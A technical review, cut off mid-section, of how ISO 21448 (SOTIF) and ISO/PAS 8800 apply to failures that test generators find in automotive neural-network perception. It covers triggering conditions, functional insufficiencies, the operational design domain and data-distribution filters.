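# Neural network failures found by testing under ISO 21448: triggering conditions, unknown hazardous scenarios and the choice of response

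## Unsafe behaviour without a fault: the standards and basic terms

A car's pedestrian detector can run exactly as built, on sound hardware, and still miss a person in the road. In road vehicles, this kind of danger falls under "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), for which the international standard is ISO 21448. The subject has become more important because many detectors are now neural networks, and testing tools can find thousands of failures in them. Someone then has to decide what each failure means for the vehicle's safety, and whether to change the system, monitor for the condition behind the failure, or keep the vehicle out of that condition.

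Cars already on sale show the problem. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) describes tests for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. Kidd and Spivey drove three 2023-model SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk at night, varying the street lighting and the mannequin's clothes. All three cars had automatic emergency braking that relied on forward cameras, and two also had radar. When the mannequin wore black clothing with reflective strips at the joints, which help human drivers recognise a walking person, the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow down, whatever the lighting. Both slowed in at least some conditions when the mannequin wore plain black. The Subaru Forester stopped in time in every trial except one in which the mannequin wore the strips.

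Kidd and Spivey suspect that the strips broke up the human outline. They conclude that either the hardware is insufficient or the detection algorithms are too brittle, but they could not tell which from outside the cars. They tested three vehicles with at most three trials per condition, which is too few to estimate a failure rate for cars in general. A broken part is an unlikely explanation, though, because the same car brakes once the clothing changes. The finding matters beyond the test track because road workers and emergency crews wear clothing with similar strips.

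### Faults and functional insufficiencies

ISO 26262, the older safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with malfunctions. These can be random hardware failures, such as a memory chip wearing out, or systematic ones, such as a coding error present in every copy of the car. Engineers who apply the standard assume that the intended functionality is safe and look for faults that could make the system depart from it. A loose camera cable in a braking system is such a fault. If the system works as intended but its designers never thought of reflective strips, it has no fault, and even a sound ISO 26262 analysis could pass it.

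ISO (2022) notes in the introduction to ISO 21448 that a system free of such faults can still cause hazardous behaviour, for example because it cannot perceive its surroundings correctly or copes badly with variations in sensor input. ISO adds that these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. It calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, meaning a gap in the specification or a limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition (a specific condition of the driving scenario) activates it. Leaving an uncommon road sign out of the specification creates a gap, while a sensor's limited range is a technical limit. The reflective strips could be an example of either. Perhaps nobody required the system to recognise people dressed that way, or perhaps somebody did and the detector could not do it.

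SOTIF is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. Its boundary with ISO 26262 is less clear than the two standards' terms suggest. ISO concedes that one could read a functional insufficiency as a kind of systematic fault, but justifies the separate standard on the practical ground that insufficiencies need different measures. This seems right, because engineers can find a coding error by comparing the product with its design, whereas finding an insufficiency requires comparing the design itself with the conditions the vehicle meets on the road.

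### Perception networks and the programs that test them

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, such as camera images, into a description of the surroundings, including where pedestrians and lane markings are. Engineers train it on a large set of labelled examples, adjusting its numerical weights until its outputs match the labels, rather than writing its rules by hand. The training distribution is the probability distribution from which those examples came. It describes which streets, weather and clothing appear and in what proportions. An input that is unlikely under that distribution is called out-of-distribution, and good results on the training data are weak evidence that the network's output for it will be right.

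In a conventional design, somebody states the engineering assumptions. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that in a trained system these assumptions are implicit in the architecture and the training data. For example, a data set that contains no pedestrians with reflective strips at the knees can have much the same effect as assuming that pedestrians do not wear them, which no engineer would write into a requirements document.

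Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, distinguish a lack of generalisation, where a system reacts unpredictably to new events, from a lack of robustness, where it behaves inconsistently on similar inputs. A network that lacks robustness can fail on an image that differs only slightly from one it handles well.

A test generator is a program that creates or alters inputs to find ones on which a neural network fails. Many generators work on images. *TigAug* (2025), a paper on testing traffic-light detectors, traces these back to DeepXplore, which changed the lighting of driving scenes and covered parts of them with small rectangles, and to DeepTest, which used a wider set of transformations. Later tools synthesised weather or pasted extra objects into the background. This kind of testing works because the correct answer often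 stays the same after the alteration. If a pedestrian was in the picture before the program added fog, the pedestrian is still there afterwards, and a detector that no longer reports one has failed.

*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes a recent tool of this kind, which has the same name as the paper. It has 38 static alterations, including noise, blur, fog and snow, plus moving effects such as raindrops that settle on the lens and drift down it. The tool can alter stored images and compare the network's outputs with the known answers. It can also intercept a running simulator's camera frames, alter each one before the driving system receives it, and log collisions or lane departures. In the simplest simulator mode, it strengthens one alteration step by step until the system fails or the alteration reaches the top of its scale.

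Testers have to decide which altered images make a fair test. Leonhard and colleagues inspected every alteration by eye and excluded from the standard set any that distorted the scene unrealistically, for example by removing the road or turning the picture upside down. To find the maximum strength of each static effect, three assessors increased it until a person could no longer tell from the image what the driver should do, and the limit was set just below that point. This rule is sensible because any failure within the limits occurs on an image from which a human could still have driven. It does not establish whether the synthetic fog looks like real fog, or how often a car would encounter such fog.

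Other generators search a simulator for dangerous situations instead of altering pixels. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) includes a case similar to the one at the start of this section, in which a car with automated emergency braking drives along a straight road and a pedestrian crosses in front of it. Three numbers describe each test: the car's target speed, the distance at which the pedestrian sets off and the pedestrian's walking speed.

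1. The program draws 20 combinations of the three numbers, spread across their permitted ranges, and simulates each one.
2. It scores every run by how close the car came to breaking a safety requirement, for instance by the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian. A separate pass-or-fail rule, called an oracle, marks the runs in which the car did break it.
3. It favours the more dangerous combinations, mixes their numbers, changes some of them slightly and simulates the results.
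4. It repeats the last two steps until the time is up (three hours in this case) and returns every run that failed.

Whether a scenario ends in a failure depends partly on the simulator. Sorokin and colleagues used a detailed simulator, which models lidar sensing and vehicle physics, and a faster one, which gives the driving system the true positions of obstacles. Their method learns to predict where the two will agree, uses the faster simulator there, and runs the detailed one for the rest. It found on average 2.1 times as many failures, all confirmed in the detailed simulator, as a search that used the detailed simulator alone. The faster simulator cannot expose perception failures such as a missed pedestrian, because the driving system does not have to detect pedestrians in it.

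### Scenes, hazards and levels of automation

ISO 21448 defines a scene as a snapshot of the environment, including the road, the weather, other road users and the relationships among them. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, together with the actions and events that connect them and the vehicle's goals, such as staying between the lane markings. A photograph of a person at the kerb at night shows at most one scene, while the person stepping out as the car approaches at 40 km/h is a scenario.

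A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. A wrong output from one network is not yet a hazard, since another sensor may detect a pedestrian the network missed and the car may brake anyway. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Risk is unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable in a given context, according to what ISO calls "valid societal moral concepts". The definition sets no numerical threshold, so each developer has to choose one or argue in some other way that the risk is acceptable.

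The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a driving automation system is specified to function. It can include places, times of day and weather, as well as facts about the vehicle, such as its speed and what its sensors can perceive. The system's level of automation determines how much it is responsible for within those conditions. ISO takes its scale of levels from SAE J3016, the industry's standard taxonomy.

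| Level | What the system does | What is left to a person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no automation) | None of the driving | All of the driving |
| 1 (assistance) | Shares the steering and speed control | Shares that control, watches the road, reacts to it and steps in when something goes wrong |
| 2 (partial) | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road, reacts to it and steps in when something goes wrong |
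| 3 (conditional) | Also watches the road and reacts to it | Stays ready to take over if needed |
| 4 (high) | Also copes by itself when something goes wrong, but only inside a limited ODD | No part of the driving inside the ODD |
| 5 (full) | The same as at level 4, with no limit on the ODD | No part of the driving anywhere |

The risk from a test failure depends heavily on the level of automation. If a level 2 system misses a pedestrian, the driver should be watching the road and may brake in time. At level 4, nobody in the car has that job, so the same miss by the same network can be much more dangerous.

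### What each document is for

ISO 21448 began as *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), a publicly available specification, which is ISO guidance that has not gone through the full approval of an International Standard. According to ANSI, the US standards body, that text was meant especially for emergency intervention systems and driving automation levels 1 and 2, and higher levels might need additional measures. The 2022 edition replaced it, extended the scope to levels 1 to 5 and added a clause on what happens after vehicles reach customers. It gives developers a general framework for arguing that a function is safe, with guidance on design, verification, validation and operation. It covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats, deliberate abuse and functions that already have well-trusted methods, such as airbags.

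ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is another publicly available specification and covers neural networks more fully. It tailors or extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI elements and ISO 21448 for their functional insufficiencies. Its additions include a model of how AI errors arise, a way of deriving safety requirements for a trained component, and guidance on managing data. ISO leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle-level standards, so a team cannot use ISO/PAS 8800 alone to decide whether a failing detector is dangerous. Although the specification focuses mainly on machine learning, it does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. BSI, the British standards body, applies the framework to an object detector in its report *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025).

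UL 4600, a standard from the US organisation UL, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), sets out what the safety case for such a vehicle must address. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument covers the vehicle as well as the infrastructure, services and maintenance on which safety may depend, and it includes encounters with pedestrians. UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and expects design teams to add to its lists of points to consider. The braking systems that Kidd and Spivey tested are within the scope of ISO 21448 but outside that of UL 4600, because a human drives those cars. UL published the first edition in April 2020, the second in March 2022 and the third, which added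 examples for trucks, in March 2023.

*Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) covers the safety of complete level 3 and level 4 driving systems, from design through the period after deployment.

ISO registered a project for a second edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* in October 2025, and study of a working draft started on 3 July 2026. That is the latest recorded step, and an early one, so the 2022 edition remains the one to use. The draft's published scope is the same as that of the 2022 edition, so outsiders can only guess what the draft changes.

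A series of full standards is due to replace ISO/PAS 8800. On 7 October 2026 ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements that later parts can refine for machine learning. The vocabulary may change, since the 2024 scope of ISO/PAS 8800 lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements, while the scope of the new series lists only "AI errors".

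### A thousand failing images

Suppose a team runs a test generator on its pedestrian detector overnight and has a thousand failing images in the morning. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) observes that developers design test generators to maximise the number of failures. The count therefore reflects how long and how well the generator searched at least as much as the danger on the road. Hundreds of the images may come from one weakness, and others may show a kind of fog that no camera will ever record. The images don't show how likely each situation is or what the whole vehicle would have done next. But one of them may show a real danger, such as a road worker in reflective strips whom the detector misses. The team has to work out which images point to a condition that its vehicles will meet and that could make them behave dangerously, how much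 risk that condition brings, and what to do about it.

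## What counts as a triggering condition

ISO 21448 defines "triggering condition" in entry 3.30 (ISO, 2022). A failing test image does not meet this definition, although it may lead engineers to a condition that does. Each phrase of the definition excludes something that a test generator might find.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

The definition begins with a "specific condition of a scenario", so a triggering condition has to be something the vehicle can meet on the road, such as low sun, or something its driver can do. Because the condition must be "specific", "bad weather" is probably too broad if only wet snow on the camera causes the problem.

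A triggering condition "serves as an initiator for a subsequent system reaction", so it must help cause that reaction, not merely be present when the system fails. A note to the definition allows for several conditions that develop gradually, as when dusk falls and rain then wets the road.

The reaction must be one "contributing to" hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. It need not be the only cause, so a condition can qualify even if the vehicle becomes dangerous only when something else also goes wrong.

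A condition also meets the definition if it contributes to the system's inability to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, reasonably foreseeable indirect misuse. People who test pedestrian detectors can easily overlook this part. Misuse is use that the manufacturer did not intend. Direct misuse can itself cause hazardous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a highway function in a city and the car does not react to a stop sign. ISO counts direct misuse as a potential triggering condition. Indirect misuse, such as falling asleep at the wheel of a level 2 car, does not cause the car to make an error, but it leaves no one to correct one. Falling asleep is therefore not a triggering condition, but a condition that prevents the driver-monitoring camera from detecting it can be.

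ISO gives an example in which two triggering conditions affect a level 2 highway assistant. One condition acts on a weakness in the car's sensing and makes it follow a wrong path. The other acts on a weakness in the driver-monitoring camera and stops it from detecting that the driver is inattentive. Harm requires both conditions and an inattentive driver. A team that ran its test generator only on the outward-facing cameras would find at most one of the two conditions.

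### From the condition to harm

In ISO 21448's example of a triggering condition, a car's automated emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The example stops there, but ISO's general model of how harm occurs includes two further steps.

1. **Triggering condition.** While driving on a highway, the car meets a circumstance that leads it to misidentify the sign. ISO does not specify the circumstance. It might be a large sign that appears straight ahead because the road curves.
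2. **Functional insufficiency.** The circumstance activates a weakness in the braking system, such as inaccurate perception or an algorithm that misclassifies objects.
3. **Output insufficiency.** The perception element reports a vehicle that is not there.
4. **Hazardous behaviour.** The car brakes at X g for Y seconds.
5. **Hazardous event.** The braking happens where it can do harm, for instance with another car close behind.
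6. **Harm.** The driver behind cannot avoid a collision, and somebody is hurt.

The sign alone is not the triggering condition, since the car presumably passes most signs without braking. The car behind is not the triggering condition either, because ISO treats the circumstances in which a hazard can lead to harm as contributing factors, which matter only once the vehicle has behaved dangerously.

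ISO leaves X and Y open, so the developer must settle them. ISO notes elsewhere in the definitions that an acceptance criterion can consist of physical parameters that determine when a behaviour counts as hazardous. If a developer's limits allow light braking for a fraction of a second, a circumstance that causes only that is not a triggering condition for that car, however badly the network misread the sign.

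The vehicle's architecture determines whether a wrong output from one element is enough to cause hazardous behaviour. In ISO 21448, a single-point functional insufficiency is a weakness in one element that leads directly to hazardous behaviour once a triggering condition activates it, while a multiple-point functional insufficiency does so only together with weaknesses in other elements. If a car relies on its camera alone to decide when to brake, a detector that misses pedestrians in low sun has a single-point insufficiency. If a radar can also start the braking by itself, the same detector has a multiple-point insufficiency, because the car fails to brake only if the radar misses the pedestrian too.

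One condition may activate both weaknesses, and then the second sensor helps much less than one would expect from the parts list. In the night tests by Kidd and Spivey, only one of the three cars lacked radar, so at least one of the two that did not slow down for the mannequin with reflective strips must have had it. Either that car's radar also missed the mannequin or its braking logic did not act on radar alone, and outsiders cannot tell which.

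### Potential and established conditions

ISO lets engineers write "potential triggering condition" until they have established that the condition can start such a reaction, and "potential functional insufficiency" for the matching weakness. Engineers have to establish the two together because ISO defines each through the other. The condition activates the insufficiency, and functional insufficiencies lead to hazardous behaviour "by definition", or to the failure to deal with misuse. If a detector's limit can never contribute to either outcome, because the rest of the car always makes up for it, it is not a functional insufficiency. The same network could therefore have a functional insufficiency in a camera-only car and none in a car with better sensors.

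Both labels for a failing input from a test generator start as "potential", because the test has not shown which condition was responsible or what the vehicle would have done. Kidd and Spivey, by contrast, knew what clothing was used and how the cars behaved, but not what weakness inside the cars was responsible. The reflective strips can reasonably be called an established triggering condition for those cars, despite the small number of trials.

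In *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022) systematically identified 87 environmental conditions that could disturb the sensors and recognition algorithms of a level 3 vehicle. They tested 20 of these in the field, and eight led to risky behaviour. Xing and colleagues call all 87 "triggering conditions", but in ISO's terms only the eight have moved beyond "potential", and only if the risky behaviour was hazardous in the standard's sense. Another 67 remain untested, and the 12 that caused no trouble are hard to classify, since a condition that has no effect in a few trials may still cause risky behaviour in heavier rain or at a higher speed.

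The word "potential" reflects what engineers have established so far, and doesn't mean "probably harmless". The title of clause 7 of ISO 21448 refers to potential functional insufficiencies and potential triggering conditions, so a developer has to evaluate them as well as collect them. Developers who call everything a triggering condition from the start can end up with a list of a thousand entries, most of them never examined, and no way to tell which are dangerous. Later sections describe the experiments that can establish a triggering condition.

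*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) presents a method for generating scenarios and running them in the Unity simulator. It counts a scenario as a triggering condition if, at any moment of the run, the scenario exposes a gap in the system's function that violates a safety constraint. This definition is stricter than counting wrong network outputs, because the system as a whole has to do something unsafe. But it applies the term to the complete scenario, while ISO 21448 reserves it for a condition of the scenario. If a robot hits a box in a narrow, cluttered passage, someone still has to find out whether the clutter, the narrowness or the combination caused the collision.

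### One image and a recurring condition

"Low sun on a wet road" is a condition that countless different images satisfy. Engineers can describe it to each other, and a car may soon encounter it. A single image is one instance, which fixes a particular arrangement of light, road and people down to the pixel, and no car will ever record exactly the same image again.

ISO/PAS 8800 has terms for the two levels. Hawkins (2025) explains them for a road-sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, the BSI report on applying that specification. The semantic input space describes the environment in which the vehicle must operate safely, in terms of its operational design domain. The syntactic input space describes the data that reach the network, including the size and resolution of the images. Triggering conditions belong to the semantic space,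 so when a test generator causes a failure by altering pixels, which is a change in the syntactic space, the team has to translate that change into a condition in the vehicle's environment.

According to Hawkins, the specification requires developers to identify the cases in which an AI system meets its safety requirements in only part of its input space. They must report these cases to the people responsible for the larger system, including the features of the environment that trigger the known weaknesses. A folder of failing images would be of little use to those people. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on detecting cars with lidar, likewise concludes that the analysis must establish the conditions under which a detector meets its performance target.

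Xing and colleagues describe a triggering condition by its source in the environment, the stage of perception it affects and its effect there. Their example is a 2016 crash in which a Tesla's camera system did not recognise a tractor-trailer. The source was a white trailer against a brightly lit sky, the affected stage was the extraction of features from the image, and the effect was a missed object. They also distinguish two ways a recognition error can arise. Dense fog degrades the signal before it becomes an image, so the features the algorithm needs are lost. With the white trailer, the image itself may be good, but the object resembles its background. If Kidd and Spivey are right that the reflective strips broke up the human outline, the strips are another example of the second way.

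Even a good description of a triggering condition can name the wrong cause. Suppose a network fails on an image of a pedestrian in a red coat beside a parked van, with low sun on a wet road. Each of these features affects the pixels, so any one or combination of them could have caused the failure. A team that records "low sun on a wet road" because it sounds plausible is guessing. To test the guess, it needs more images in which the sun stays low and the coat and van change.

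### How errors build up over time

A camera delivers many images a second and a car seldom acts on just one, so missing a stop sign in a single frame matters little. In Hawkins's example, the detector must correctly identify stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres of the vehicle on its planned path. If that figure is an average over all signs, however, a detector could reach it by missing one sign in twenty in every frame and never missing the others. The car might then drive past the missed sign without stopping.

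Safety therefore depends on the pattern of errors, for which the basic chain in ISO 21448 has no term. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) add one in *STEAM & MoSAFE*. Their SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM) replaces the single wrong output with a hazardous error sequence, a series of errors over time that results from an element's functional insufficiency and causes hazardous behaviour. A hazardous error pattern describes a class of such sequences, for instance by the total time for which the detector misses an obstacle during an approach, whether in one block or several. At vehicle level, a hazardous behaviour pattern specifies how far, and for how long, braking must depart from what was intended to be dangerous. Harder braking later can make up for a brief lapse, but only while enough distance remains.

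STEAM also classifies a scenario's conditions by their role. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give the following examples for a camera-equipped car that fails to brake.

| | Affects the system's input | Does not affect the system's input |
|---|---|---|
| **Affects whether the failure to brake leads to harm** | An obstacle in the lane ahead | Road friction |
| **Does not affect whether it leads to harm** | The obstacle's colour | Analysts can ignore these conditions |

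Only conditions in the middle column can be triggering conditions, because a condition that never reaches the sensors, messages or maps cannot cause the system to make an error. Not every condition in that column is one, however. For example, the obstacle's colour may or may not be why the detector missed it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima treat the triggering condition as the whole combination that produces the hazardous error, including the missed object itself and factors such as bad weather or the object's unusual appearance. On this reading, the triggering condition in the night tests is a person wearing reflective strips on dark clothing on a crosswalk at night, not the strips alone.

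The companion method, Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors (MoSAFE), works backwards from the vehicle.

1. The analyst builds a simple model of the road situation and the car's driving policy, such as braking for a stationary vehicle ahead.
2. The analyst injects departures from the intended behaviour, such as interrupted or insufficient braking, and finds which of them are hazardous and how severe the result would be.
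3. The analyst adds the design of the driving system and the conditions that affect its inputs, and then derives the error patterns in each module that would produce the hazardous behaviour. The technique is weakest-precondition reasoning, borrowed from program verification, which seeks the broadest set of errors that leads to a given outcome.
4. A fault tree, a diagram of how causes combine, connects the patterns. From it the analyst can set an upper limit on how often each AI component may produce a hazardous pattern.

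An exact answer in the third step can be too hard to compute. The method then uses a wider set that includes some harmless error sequences, which errs on the safe side but can make the requirements tougher than necessary. The results are also only as good as the models of the car and the road. Still, STEAM gives a team something to check its images against. A condition that makes the detector drop one frame now and then is unlikely to be a triggering condition, while one that blinds it for two seconds of a three-second approach very probably is. (Both durations are illustrative.)

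### AI errors and their root causes

The causal chain in ISO 21448 starts at the triggering condition. For a neural network, engineers also need to know what caused the insufficiency. Clause 6.7 of ISO/PAS 8800 gives a causal model for this, with subclauses on the cause-and-effect chain, classes of root cause and classifying errors by their impact on safety.

*Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800* (2025), a set of training slides from the vendor Jama Software, describes AI safety in the specification as the absence of unreasonable risk from AI errors, which can result from faults or functional insufficiencies. The term therefore also covers errors outside SOTIF, such as those caused by a defective memory chip. The slides list three kinds of root cause for functional insufficiencies of an AI component: problems with the data, such as a poor collection strategy; problems with the design, such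 as how engineers optimised the model's parameters; and insufficient requirements.

The extended chain therefore starts with a root cause during development, which leaves an insufficiency in the trained network. The insufficiency may have no effect for years until a triggering condition activates it on the road. The network then makes an AI error, and the rest of the chain follows as in ISO 21448. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) points out that the specification defines an AI model as one that human knowledge does not completely define. This definition includes learned networks and some older expert systems, but excludes programs that only follow preset rules.

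Burton (2022) presents a similar, earlier model in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*. Burton traces insufficiencies in a trained model to limits in its training data or architecture. Inputs that Burton calls triggering conditions expose these insufficiencies and produce wrong outputs. A safety-related failure follows only if later processing, such as a plausibility check, does not compensate sufficiently. Burton leaves the adequacy of the requirements to a separate argument, whereas the slides treat inadequate requirements as a root cause. Burton also uses "triggering condition" more loosely than ISO does by applying it to an input, which is easy to do when the work consists of feeding images to a network.

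Failures with the same triggering condition can have different root causes, and each cause needs a different repair. For example, a detector might miss people wearing reflective strips because nobody collected pictures of them, because the network works at too coarse a resolution, or because no requirement mentioned such clothing.

### Hard cases

An adversarial patch is a pattern computed to make a network fail, such as a sticker that stops a detector from recognising a stop sign. A deliberate patch is not a triggering condition under ISO 21448, because the standard excludes cybersecurity threats and its definition of misuse leaves out use intended to cause harm. ISO refers attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434, the automotive cybersecurity standard, but that wording fits a break-in to the car's computers better than a sticker on a sign, which touches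 nothing in the car. According to Jama Software, clause 9.5.6 of ISO/PAS 8800 includes adversarial attacks among the considerations for deriving safety requirements, even though cybersecurity is outside that document's scope.

The exclusion doesn't cover natural patterns that have the same effect. Hawkins mentions trees and advertising boards that a detector might take for stop signs. These are potential triggering conditions because nobody put them there to deceive a car and any driver may pass them. The attacker's intention determines which standard covers the sticker, but the network has the same weakness in both cases. A team that finds a successful patch should pass it to its security colleagues, keep the weakness on its own list, and look for ordinary patterns that activate it.

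Pixel noise that no camera produces is not a triggering condition, because the definition requires a condition of a scenario. It may still indicate a potential functional insufficiency, since a network that changes its answer over invisible noise may also do so over the grain of a real night-time image. The next section covers how to judge whether an input is realistic. A broken camera can also produce strange noise, but then the cause is a fault and ISO 26262 applies. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns sensor problems to ISO 21448 or ISO 26262 by root cause and finds some that do not fit clearly under either. For example, a cracked lens is a hardware fault, but the moisture that condenses behind the crack is an environmental effect.

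A failure is harder to classify when nobody can describe what triggered it. For example, a detector may miss a pedestrian in a realistic image but find the same pedestrian in an almost identical one, and the engineers see no difference that matters. Nolte and colleagues attribute this lack of robustness to the strong nonlinearity of learned models. Under ISO's definition, a triggering condition must be specific but need not have a name, and the standard recognizes that an insufficiency can be unknown at a given point in a system's life. It is sensible to keep the case open as a potential triggering condition, because discarding it as a fluke would reward the team for not understanding its own network.

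A developer can still set a limit on how often failures of this kind occur. In an example requirement from Jama Software, the probability of missing a nearby pedestrian in two consecutive frames must stay below one in a million per hour. Such a limit covers errors with unknown causes, but it does not help predict where the next one will happen.

The last case is an animal missing from the training data. UL Solutions, a testing and consulting company, uses it to explain ISO/PAS 8800 in *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*. An insufficient specification leads to a data set without a certain class of animal, and the network later misses or misclassifies such an animal on the road. The company calls the animal's presence on the road the triggering condition. This fits the definition well if the car as a whole then fails to respond safely.

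The root cause also depends on whether the specification mentioned the animal. If it did not, the gap is in the requirements, much like ISO's example of an uncommon road sign that nobody specified. If it did, but the data team found no pictures, the problem is in the data. Hawkins's example is close to this second case. The detector is for British roads but the images come from Germany, so the developers remove the signs that do not apply in Britain. That does not add any British signs that German roads lack, and the first such sign the car meets could be a triggering condition that was foreseeable from the data set alone.

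## Training distribution, specification and operational design domain

When a detector fails on a generated image, somebody on the team is likely to object that the network never saw anything like it in training. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether the failure matters. The objection mixes up four questions:

- **Does the input resemble the training data?** The answer helps engineers find the root cause and choose a repair.
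- **Does the specification cover it?** If so, the trained network fell short. If not, the requirements did.
- **Does it lie inside the operational design domain (ODD)?** If so, the car has to cope with it in normal use.
- **Could it occur at all?** An image that no camera on a road could record does not show a triggering condition, though it may hint at a weakness.

### Where the boundaries lie

Some inputs are more likely than others under the training distribution, but it has no sharp boundary, so someone has to choose the likelihood below which an input counts as out-of-distribution. An unusual combination of elements, such as a cyclist with an open umbrella at a tunnel entrance, can put a scene below that threshold even if each element is common in the data.

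People write the specification to define what the car must do, and the ODD to define the conditions in which it must do it. The specification may not cover everything in the ODD. For example, ISO's uncommon road sign may stand on a street inside the ODD although nobody specified a response to it. Whether an input could occur depends only on the world and on what the car's camera can record, not on these documents or data sets.

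The training distribution, the specification and the operational design domain can each cover different conditions. In a hypothetical example, a developer specifies a level 4 driving function for city streets by day and night, in dry weather and rain, but not for motorways or snow. The training images come from a city in summer and from a purchased data set that includes motorways. No one in the images wears reflective strips.

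| | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| **In distribution** | A pedestrian in a dark coat crosses under a street lamp | A lorry changes lanes on a motorway |
| **Out of distribution** | A road worker in reflective strips crosses at night | Heavy snow hides the kerb and the lane markings |

The car may handle the lorry well because the network learned from similar pictures, but motorways are still outside the ODD. By contrast, the network has learned nothing about clothing like the road worker's, yet the developer has specified the car for the street and the hour at which the worker crosses.

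Failures outside the ODD can still be dangerous, because cars can end up there. A driver may switch the system on outside the ODD given in the user manual, which ISO 21448 counts as direct misuse whether or not the car has a location check meant to prevent it. Snow can also start in the middle of a trip. The standard mentions leaving the ODD as an event that can lead to hazardous behaviour and calls for a response, which at level 4 has to come from the system itself. If the invented car's detector fails in heavy snow, the developer therefore has to ask whether the car detects the snow and reaches a safe state before the failure can cause harm.

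### Why a gap in the data does not narrow the ODD

ISO 21448 takes its definition of the ODD from SAE J3016, which defines it as the conditions under which a system is "designed to function". In a note to the definition, ISO explains that "designed" means "specified" in ISO 21448. The developer therefore sets the ODD by specifying it, and training a network only on summer pictures does not limit the ODD to summer, even if training is considered part of design.

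The developer therefore remains responsible for an out-of-distribution failure inside the ODD, even if missing training images explain it. If the car behaves dangerously around people wearing reflective strips, it has a functional insufficiency, whether no requirement covered such people or the detector could not meet a requirement that did.

In another note to the same definition, ISO includes conditions of the driving system itself in the ODD, such as the vehicle's speed and its "perception sensing capabilities". If a detector can't recognise reflective strips, the developer probably can't use this note to argue that people who wear them are outside the ODD, because the conditions in the ODD are specified ones. A developer could specify a capability by stating in advance that the car drives only while its camera can see 80 metres ahead (an illustrative figure). But if the developer finds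 a blind spot in testing and then declares it a boundary, that changes the ODD, and the developer would have to justify the change like any other.

### Refining the input space

The ODD is too coarse to guide the training of one network. The data team cannot tell from "city streets by day and night" which postures, clothes or distances the pedestrian detector has to handle. ISO/PAS 8800 covers how to add this detail in clause 9.5.3, "Refinement of the input space definition for AI safety lifecycle", which is less than a page long. In ISO's public contents list, it comes after a clause on deriving refined safety requirements to manage uncertainty and before one on restricting how often output insufficiencies occur. That order makes sense because a limit on the failure rate means little until the team has decided which inputs count.

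Hawkins's distinction between the semantic input space (the environment) and the syntactic one (the data that reach the network) helps to show what refinement could involve. For the invented car, engineers might proceed as follows:

1. They take a condition from the ODD, such as city streets at night.
2. They list what can vary within it and affect the detector: people's height, posture and clothing, how much of them a parked car hides, and the type of street lighting.
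3. They translate the list into properties of the data, such as the range of image brightness and the smallest number of pixels a distant child occupies.
4. They compare both lists with the training and test data and record what is missing.

If the second step produces "clothing with reflective strips", the fourth reveals the gap before any test generator runs. If nobody thinks of the strips, a failing image can show that the list is incomplete. This kind of refinement should only add detail. If the engineers leave out people in unusual clothing because no pictures are available, they have excluded part of what the vehicle-level specification required, and the people responsible for the whole vehicle may not find out.

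### Filters based on the training data

Several researchers on test generators assume, by contrast, that a failure deserves attention only if the input resembles the training data. In *Cats are not fish*, Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020) ran 451 experimental configurations with 42 networks and 1.2 million test inputs. They wanted to separate "meaningful errors", caused by poor model quality, from outliers that the model cannot handle for lack of training data. Retraining that took the distribution into account outperformed retraining that ignored it by up to 21.5%.

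A follow-up, *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing* (Berend, 2021), put such a filter into the test loop. The program altered images with eight common operations, such as rotations and colour changes, and scored how far each result departed from the training data. It treated anything beyond the 99th percentile of the training scores as irrelevant to the task. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, this removed 55.44% of the errors found by one search method (from 24,646 to 10,983), but only 9.76% of those found by another.

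In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) treated a test input as valid only if it came from the training distribution. They ran three test generators on eight networks that read handwritten digits or house numbers. They judged validity with a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild the training images, which rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately. By this measure, 42% of the generated tests were invalid on average, and one generator produced only invalid tests.

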